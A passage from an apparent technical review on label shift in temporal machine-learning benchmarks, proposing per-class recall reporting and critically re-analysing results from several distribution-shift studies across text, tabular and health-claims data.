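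Iovine and colleagues propose comparing the old classifier with a newly trained one, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the example with two bell curves, the old classifier keeps about 90% of the achievable accuracy after class A shrinks to 10% of the data. Iovine and colleagues would fairly count the missing 10% as a failure to adapt, but moving one threshold would recover it.

Label shift can also look like harder data. If a class that every classifier finds difficult becomes more common, the old and new classifiers both become less accurate, and the ratio of their accuracies may hardly change. On the satellite images, most of the methods that Iovine and colleagues tested kept between 63% and 80% of the achievable accuracy. The images cover 62 kinds of land use, and changes in the proportions of these classes could account for some of the loss, but the researchers don't consider this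 possibility in their paper.

### What a benchmark could report

Benchmark designers already have the labels for every later period, so they could measure the effect of label shift with little extra work. The most useful addition would be the number of examples and the recall for each class in every time slice. For the arXiv task, that means 172 counts and 172 recalls for each of the six later years, which would fit in a small file.

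With those figures, anyone could calculate accuracy at a fixed reference mix. This is the accuracy the classifier would have in a later period if the class proportions had stayed as they were:

accuracy at the reference mix = Σ p(y) R_t(y)

Here p(y) is the class proportion in the training period, R_t(y) is the recall of class y in time slice t, and the sum runs over all classes. Demographers do something similar when they compare death rates between countries by calculating what each country's rate would be if its population had a standard mix of ages.

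Suppose a classifier sorts articles into three sections that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a news site. Its recalls are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. Later the proportions are 30%, 30% and 40%, and the recalls are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45. The four possible combinations give these accuracies:

| | Earlier proportions | Later proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recalls | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Later recalls | 72.5% | 64.5% |

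An ordinary temporal benchmark would show only a drop of 11.5 points, from 76.0% to 64.5%. At the reference mix, the later score is 72.5%, so lower recall accounts for 3.5 points of the drop and the new class proportions for the other 8. The order of calculation doesn't matter in this example. When it does, the averaging method described earlier gives a single answer.

Designers can get the 68.0% by resampling held-out examples from the training period to match the later proportions. The articles in each section are still the old ones, so any change in the score comes from the class proportions, apart from sampling noise. Resampling isn't needed for the accuracy of a fixed classifier, which can already be calculated from the recalls and the later proportions. It is more useful for measures that aren't simple averages over the classes, such as F1 or calibration error, and for testing methods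 that adapt to unlabelled data, as in the experiments by Garg and colleagues.

Small classes would make these figures less precise. The satellite data has 3,850 images for 2013, or about 62 per land-use class, so the standard error of a typical class's recall would be around 6 percentage points. Designers could combine several years or report a margin of error. They would also have to list new classes separately, because a class absent from the training period has a weight of zero in the reference mix.

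A benchmark could also test the ordinary classifier with its probabilities adjusted for the later class proportions, once using the true proportions and once using an estimate from unlabelled data. The first test would show how much of the drop in performance a developer could recover without retraining. The second would show how much of that they could recover before any new labels arrive.

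## What studies that measured label proportions found

Some researchers have measured class proportions alongside performance. In some of their tasks, performance fell sharply even though the proportions stayed the same. In others, the change in proportions accounted for the whole drop.

### Tweets, publishers and news frames

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on eight tasks with text from different periods. For each test set, they compared a classifier trained on text from the same period with classifiers trained on older or newer text. They tested all the classifiers in each comparison on the same examples, so harder examples in one period can't explain the differences in their scores.

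To measure how quickly training data go out of date, they calculated this quantity for each training period s and test period t:

D(s → t) = −[S(s → t) − S(t → t)] × sign(s − t)

S(s → t) is the score on period t after training on period s. The last factor is +1 if the training data are newer than the test data and −1 if they are older, so a steady loss in both directions forms a single rising line. The loss per year is the slope of the best-fitting line, averaged over test periods.

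They also compared the class proportions in each period with those in the first period, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for one set of proportions and q for the other, it is

KL = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The result is zero when the two sets are the same. With natural logarithms, it is 0.02 when a 50/50 split becomes 60/40, and 0.23 when a ratio of 2 to 1 reverses. Something close to that reversal happened in a dataset of tweets by American politicians, where Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than 2 to 1 in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

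The table shows four of the tasks. The scores are macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes), multiplied by 100. The last two columns compare classifiers trained on the earliest and latest periods, both tested on the latest period.

| Task | Change in class proportions | Loss per year | Earliest classifier | Latest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | Large | 7.72 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
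| Publisher of a news article | None, by design | 5.46 | 52.4 | 88.2 |
| Main frame of a news article | Large | 0.98 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | Small | 0.26 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

The publisher task gives the clearest result. Luu and colleagues discarded articles so that Fox News, the New York Times and the Washington Post were equally common in every period. A classifier trained on articles from 2009 and 2010 scored 94.1 on articles from those years but 52.4 on articles from 2015 and 2016. Label shift can't have contributed to this drop, so each publisher's articles must have changed.

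Label shift could explain only a small part of the loss on the political tweets, even though the class proportions and the score both changed a lot. The classifier trained on 2015 tweets had a macro F1 of 91.4 on tweets from that year. If Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones 2 to 1, the least favourable way to reach that score would be to recognise every Republican tweet and about 78% of Democratic ones. If the ratio then reversed and both recalls stayed the same, macro F1 would fall to about 85. The same calculation with a ratio of 3 to 1 gives about 80. The actual score was 48.4, about what tossing a coin for each tweet would give.

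What Republicans and Democrats wrote must therefore have changed. One plausible reason is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in 2017, so a tweet attacking the White House would probably have come from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020.

By contrast, the news frame classifiers lost few points per year despite a large change in class proportions. A frame is the aspect of an issue that an article emphasises, and the classifiers had to choose among 15. Their scores were so low that they had few points to lose. On the articles from 2015 and 2016, the earliest classifier's score was 78% of the latest classifier's, compared with 62% for the political tweets and 59% for the publishers. By that measure the frames still held up best, but the difference is much smaller than the losses per year suggest.

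The gap between the latest and earliest classifiers was also larger with a better model. It grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 (41.9 against 30.0) when Luu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on unlabelled news from 2015 and 2016.

Comparing these tasks shows that performance can fall sharply without a large change in class proportions. It can't show how much such a change reduces performance, because the tasks also differ in their number of classes, their difficulty and how quickly the language changes. Macro F1 can also move with the class proportions even when the recall for every class stays fixed. The KL divergence measures only the size of the change in proportions, and changes of the same size could move examples towards classes that the model recognises well or towards ones it recognises badly.

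Luu and colleagues also measured how much vocabulary the periods shared. This overlap correlated with performance at between 0.65 and 0.84 in six of the eight tasks. But vocabulary and class proportions can both drift steadily over the years, so a correlation with either one doesn't separate their effects. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the language from changes in how text relates to labels. They warn that data collection may have suppressed changes in class proportions in some of the other tasks.

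### Matching the class mix in hate speech detection

Repeating an experiment with class proportions held fixed measures their effect more directly. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados) did this for one of five tasks on Twitter posts.

Researchers fine-tuned ten language models twice for each task. One version was trained only on tweets older than the test set, and the other on the same number of tweets, including some from the test period. The second version scored higher by an average of 4.5 points in hate speech detection, 2.4 in finding the names of people, places and organisations, 1.7 in identifying which meaning of a name applies in a tweet, and 0.8 in topic classification. It did no better in sentiment analysis.

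Hate speech detection was also the task in which the class proportions changed most. Hateful tweets were rarer in the older training data than in the training data that included the test period. Ushio and Camacho-Collados therefore discarded tweets from the newer training set until its class proportions matched the older set's, and retrained the models. The figures below are the percentage gain in accuracy from including tweets from the test period.

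| Model | Gain with the original mix | Gain with the matched mix |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, base | 7.25 | 5.19 |
| RoBERTa, large | 5.96 | −0.95 |
| BERTweet, base | 5.91 | 4.84 |
| BERTweet, large | 2.88 | −0.30 |
| BERNICE | 5.04 | 4.72 |
| TimeLM 2019, base | 4.80 | 4.16 |
| TimeLM 2020, base | 5.71 | 5.39 |
| TimeLM 2021, base | 4.51 | 5.52 |
| TimeLM 2022, base | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| TimeLM 2022, large | 4.94 | 1.89 |
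| Average | 5.20 | 3.06 |

Matching the class mix reduced the average gain by 41%, but the effect varied widely across models. Four models account for 84% of the reduction, and one model's gain increased.

The 41% may overstate the effect of the class proportions, because the matched training set was also smaller. Having fewer examples would tend to make the newer classifiers less accurate, which would shrink their advantage even if the class proportions made no difference. Discarding the same number of tweets at random, without changing the proportions, would have shown how much of the reduction came from having less data.

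The remaining gain of 3.06% can't come from a difference in the training mix. Some of it probably came from knowledge of particular events. The test tweets covered only ten days in March 2015, and many were about the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. All 30 runs that included newer data corrected the older classifiers' mistake on 15 of the 1,475 test tweets. One of these tweets insulted a contestant but did not count as hate speech. A classifier could learn such distinctions from other tweets about the same episodes, so this result is good evidence of class-conditional shift, but it doesn't reliably show how quickly hate speech detectors go out of date in general.

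### When accuracy follows the class proportions

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a much closer link between changes in class proportions and drops in accuracy in tabular data. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, they tested 19 methods on 15 two-class tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. They measured the change in class proportions as the squared difference between the shares of positive examples in the original and new populations. This measure had a correlation of 0.71 with the drop in accuracy.

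None of the 15 tasks uses earlier data for training and later data for testing. The training and test populations differ in other ways, such as region, school or type of health insurance. The results can show how class proportions affect accuracy, but not how often or how much those proportions change over time.

The correlation also combines very different cases. In a two-class task, the accuracy on the original population limits how much harm label shift can do. The worst case is that the classifier makes all its mistakes on the class that grows. Its error rate on that class is then its overall error rate divided by the class's original share, so

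largest possible fall = growth in the class's share × original error rate / original share of that class

The table applies this formula to the four tasks that Gardner and colleagues single out for their large changes in class proportions. The accuracies are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Task | Share of positives | Accuracy | Fall in points | Largest fall from label shift |
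|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct, at new schools | 69.5% → 43.7% | 93.0% → 59.1% | 33.9 | 5.9 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan, in a different credit-risk band | 25.5% → 56.9% | 74.5% → 43.1% | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Public health insurance, by disability status | 22.4% → 63.6% | 80.5% → 66.1% | 14.4 | 35.9 |
| Low college completion, at other types of institution | 12.7% → 31.1% | 94.2% → 83.0% | 11.2 | 8.4 |

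At the new schools, at least 28 of the 34 points must have come from something other than label shift. The task still strengthens the correlation because class proportions and accuracy both changed a lot.

In the loan task, by contrast, XGBoost's accuracy matches the share of negatives in both populations, as it would if the model labelled every applicant negative. Such a model has a recall of 1 on negatives and 0 on positives, so its accuracy falls by as much as the share of negatives does, however the inputs change. Most of the other methods had the same accuracies on this task. In the tasks on sepsis and on lead in children's blood, nearly all the methods also did about as well as a rule that never predicts the positive class. Part of the correlation therefore comes from classifiers that were almost useless at their chosen threshold.

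Gardner and colleagues also report that accuracy on the original population and the change in class proportions together explain more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new populations (an R² of 0.996), but that figure is misleadingly high. In an ordinary regression on XGBoost's 15 pairs of accuracies, original accuracy alone gives an R² of 0.58, and adding the change in class proportions raises it to about 0.77. They may have measured the variation from zero instead of from the average, which gives an R² of about 0.99 for the same 15 pairs with both predictors and 0.98 with original accuracy alone.

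Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks in which accuracy changed significantly. When several ways of splitting the data seemed reasonable, they picked the one with the largest drop in accuracy. The benchmark therefore excludes cases in which the class proportions changed a lot without affecting accuracy.

The study found no clear relationship between the drop in accuracy and concept shift, but its measure of concept shift was weak. The measure compares how a neural network represents inputs from the two populations without using the new population's labels, so it can't detect a case in which the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change. Its correlation with the study's measure of covariate shift was 0.99, which means the two measured nearly the same thing.

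Methods that train a classifier to withstand changes in class proportions did not eliminate the drops either. Gardner and colleagues assumed that developers have no data from the new population, not even unlabelled data. This assumption rules out methods that estimate the new proportions and correct for them, so their results don't show whether such a correction would have worked.

### Why changes in p(y|x) don't rule out label shift

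Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, seem to reach a different conclusion from similar data. They studied 169 pairs of populations, mostly American states, and divided each drop in accuracy between changes in p(x) and changes in p(y|x). In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, they attributed more than half of the drop to changes in p(y|x).

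This doesn't contradict a role for class proportions. Label shift usually changes p(y|x), and the method has no separate category for it. The calculation works as follows. Let R_P(x) be the classifier's error rate for an input x in the old population, and R_Q(x) its error rate for the same input in the new one. Let S be a population made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both. The drop is then the sum of three parts:

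- the average of R_P over S, minus its average over the old inputs (a change in p(x))
- the average of R_Q − R_P over S (a change in p(y|x))
- the average of R_Q over the new inputs, minus its average over S (a change in p(x))

In the clinic example, which is pure label shift, even a patient with the symptom had only a 7% chance of being sick when the prevalence was 1%, so a model trained then labels everyone healthy. Its error rate therefore equals the prevalence, and both rise from 1% to 10%.

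With the formula that Liu and colleagues use for S, about 13% of patients in S have the symptom. The model's error rate across S rises from 1.2% to 8.3%. The method thus attributes 7.1 of the 9 points, or 79%, to a change in p(y|x), even though the only change was in how common the disease is.

In the most detailed real example, a model trained to predict income in California was tested in Puerto Rico. The share of people below the income threshold was 58.9% in California and 89.4% in Puerto Rico, and XGBoost's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute 89% of that drop to changes in p(y|x).

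They are probably right that more than the class proportions changed in this case. For label shift to cause such a large fall in accuracy, the model would have had to classify every high earner in California correctly and make all its mistakes on low earners. If it classified low earners more accurately than high earners, as one would expect when low earners are the larger class, label shift would have raised its accuracy.

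In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model an extra input, how well each person speaks English. Its accuracy rose only from 81.4% to 81.5% in California, but from 71.8% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico. This is further evidence against strict label shift, under which an input that adds so little in one place would be unlikely to add so much in the other. The input brought no significant improvement when the model was moved from California to South Dakota.

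Only one of the seven main settings involves change over time. In it, a model trained on 2010 data from New York to predict who has public health insurance lost 6.4 points by 2017, and Liu and colleagues attribute just 13% of that loss to changes in p(y|x). This doesn't settle whether label shift played a part, because the method averages changes in the error rate, so improvements for some people could cancel out declines for others. One setting is also not enough to conclude that changes over time usually affect p(x) more than p(y|x).

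### Outcome rates in health insurance claims

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* provides far more evidence about changes over time. The researchers used records from 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes such as diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year and another on the current year, then compared their AUCs on current data. They counted a shift when the newer model was significantly better and its AUC was more than 0.01 higher.

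Researchers found shifts in 98 of 1,010 comparisons, 62 of them in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic disrupted health care. They did not count how many of the shifts involved changing outcome rates.

Strict label shift, in which only an outcome rate changes, leaves the best ranking of patients unchanged. Retraining on the current year then can't improve AUC, apart from the effects of limited data, so their test would have missed such cases. Most of the 98 cases probably involved some other change.

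The researchers describe some cases as label shift, but they use the term for any change in p(y). Their main example is a blood test of kidney function. Laboratories switched from one formula to another between 2017 and 2018, and the data had a separate outcome for each formula, so low results became rarer under the old formula and more common under the new one. A 2017 model for the new formula had learned only from laboratories that switched early. If their patients differed from other patients, p(x|y) changed too. Much of the apparent shift came from how laboratories recorded the results. When the researchers merged the separate outcomes into one, its rate stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data.

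Two other examples allow a direct test for label shift. If p(x|y) is fixed, the odds of an outcome must change by the same factor in every patient group defined by the inputs. The overall rate of inpatient consultations fell from 0.52% to 0.35%, which multiplies the odds by 0.67. The overall rate of nursing care rose from 0.35% to 0.89%, which multiplies them by 2.56. The last column applies these factors to particular groups.

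| Outcome and group | Earlier rate | Later rate | Later rate under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient consultation, patients with congestive heart failure | 7.5% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| Inpatient consultation, patients with narrowed coronary arteries | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Nursing care, patients recently discharged from a nursing facility | 16% | 55% | 33% |

The rates in all three groups changed much more than label shift predicts, so the inputs within each class changed along with the class proportions. A developer who corrected only for the new overall rate would have removed part of the error but still badly misjudged these patients' risks. The researchers chose these cases because the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed, so the examples don't show how often label shift alone would have been a good approximation.

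### Studies from 2026

More recent work has not always separated the causes of changes in performance either. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) follows a classifier's performance through nine annual groups of data, from 2010 to 2018. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift and allows several kinds to occur together, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether performance is stable.

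*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained a fraud classifier and tested it on a series of later periods. The share of fraud changed moderately and the inputs also changed, but the classifier's performance did not fall significantly in any period.

They also checked whether p(y|x) had changed by testing whether another classifier could better identify which period a transaction came from when given the fraud label as well as the inputs. Suppose 2% of transactions with a certain pattern were fraudulent in the first period and 6% in the second. A fraudulent transaction with that pattern would then be more likely to come from the second period, so the label would help. If the label doesn't help once the inputs are known, there is no sign that p(y|x) changed.

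The researchers found no evidence of such a change. If there was none, the fraud rate changed mainly because the mix of transactions changed. That is covariate shift, and it is not label shift unless the inputs determine whether a transaction is fraudulent.

However, fraud is usually rare, and a test with few fraudulent transactions can easily miss a real change. The researchers acknowledge that stable performance does not rule out concept shift. If readers had the number of frauds and the recall of each class in every period, they could use Prati and de Faria's method to check whether a change in the classifier's recall had offset the effect of the new fraud rate.
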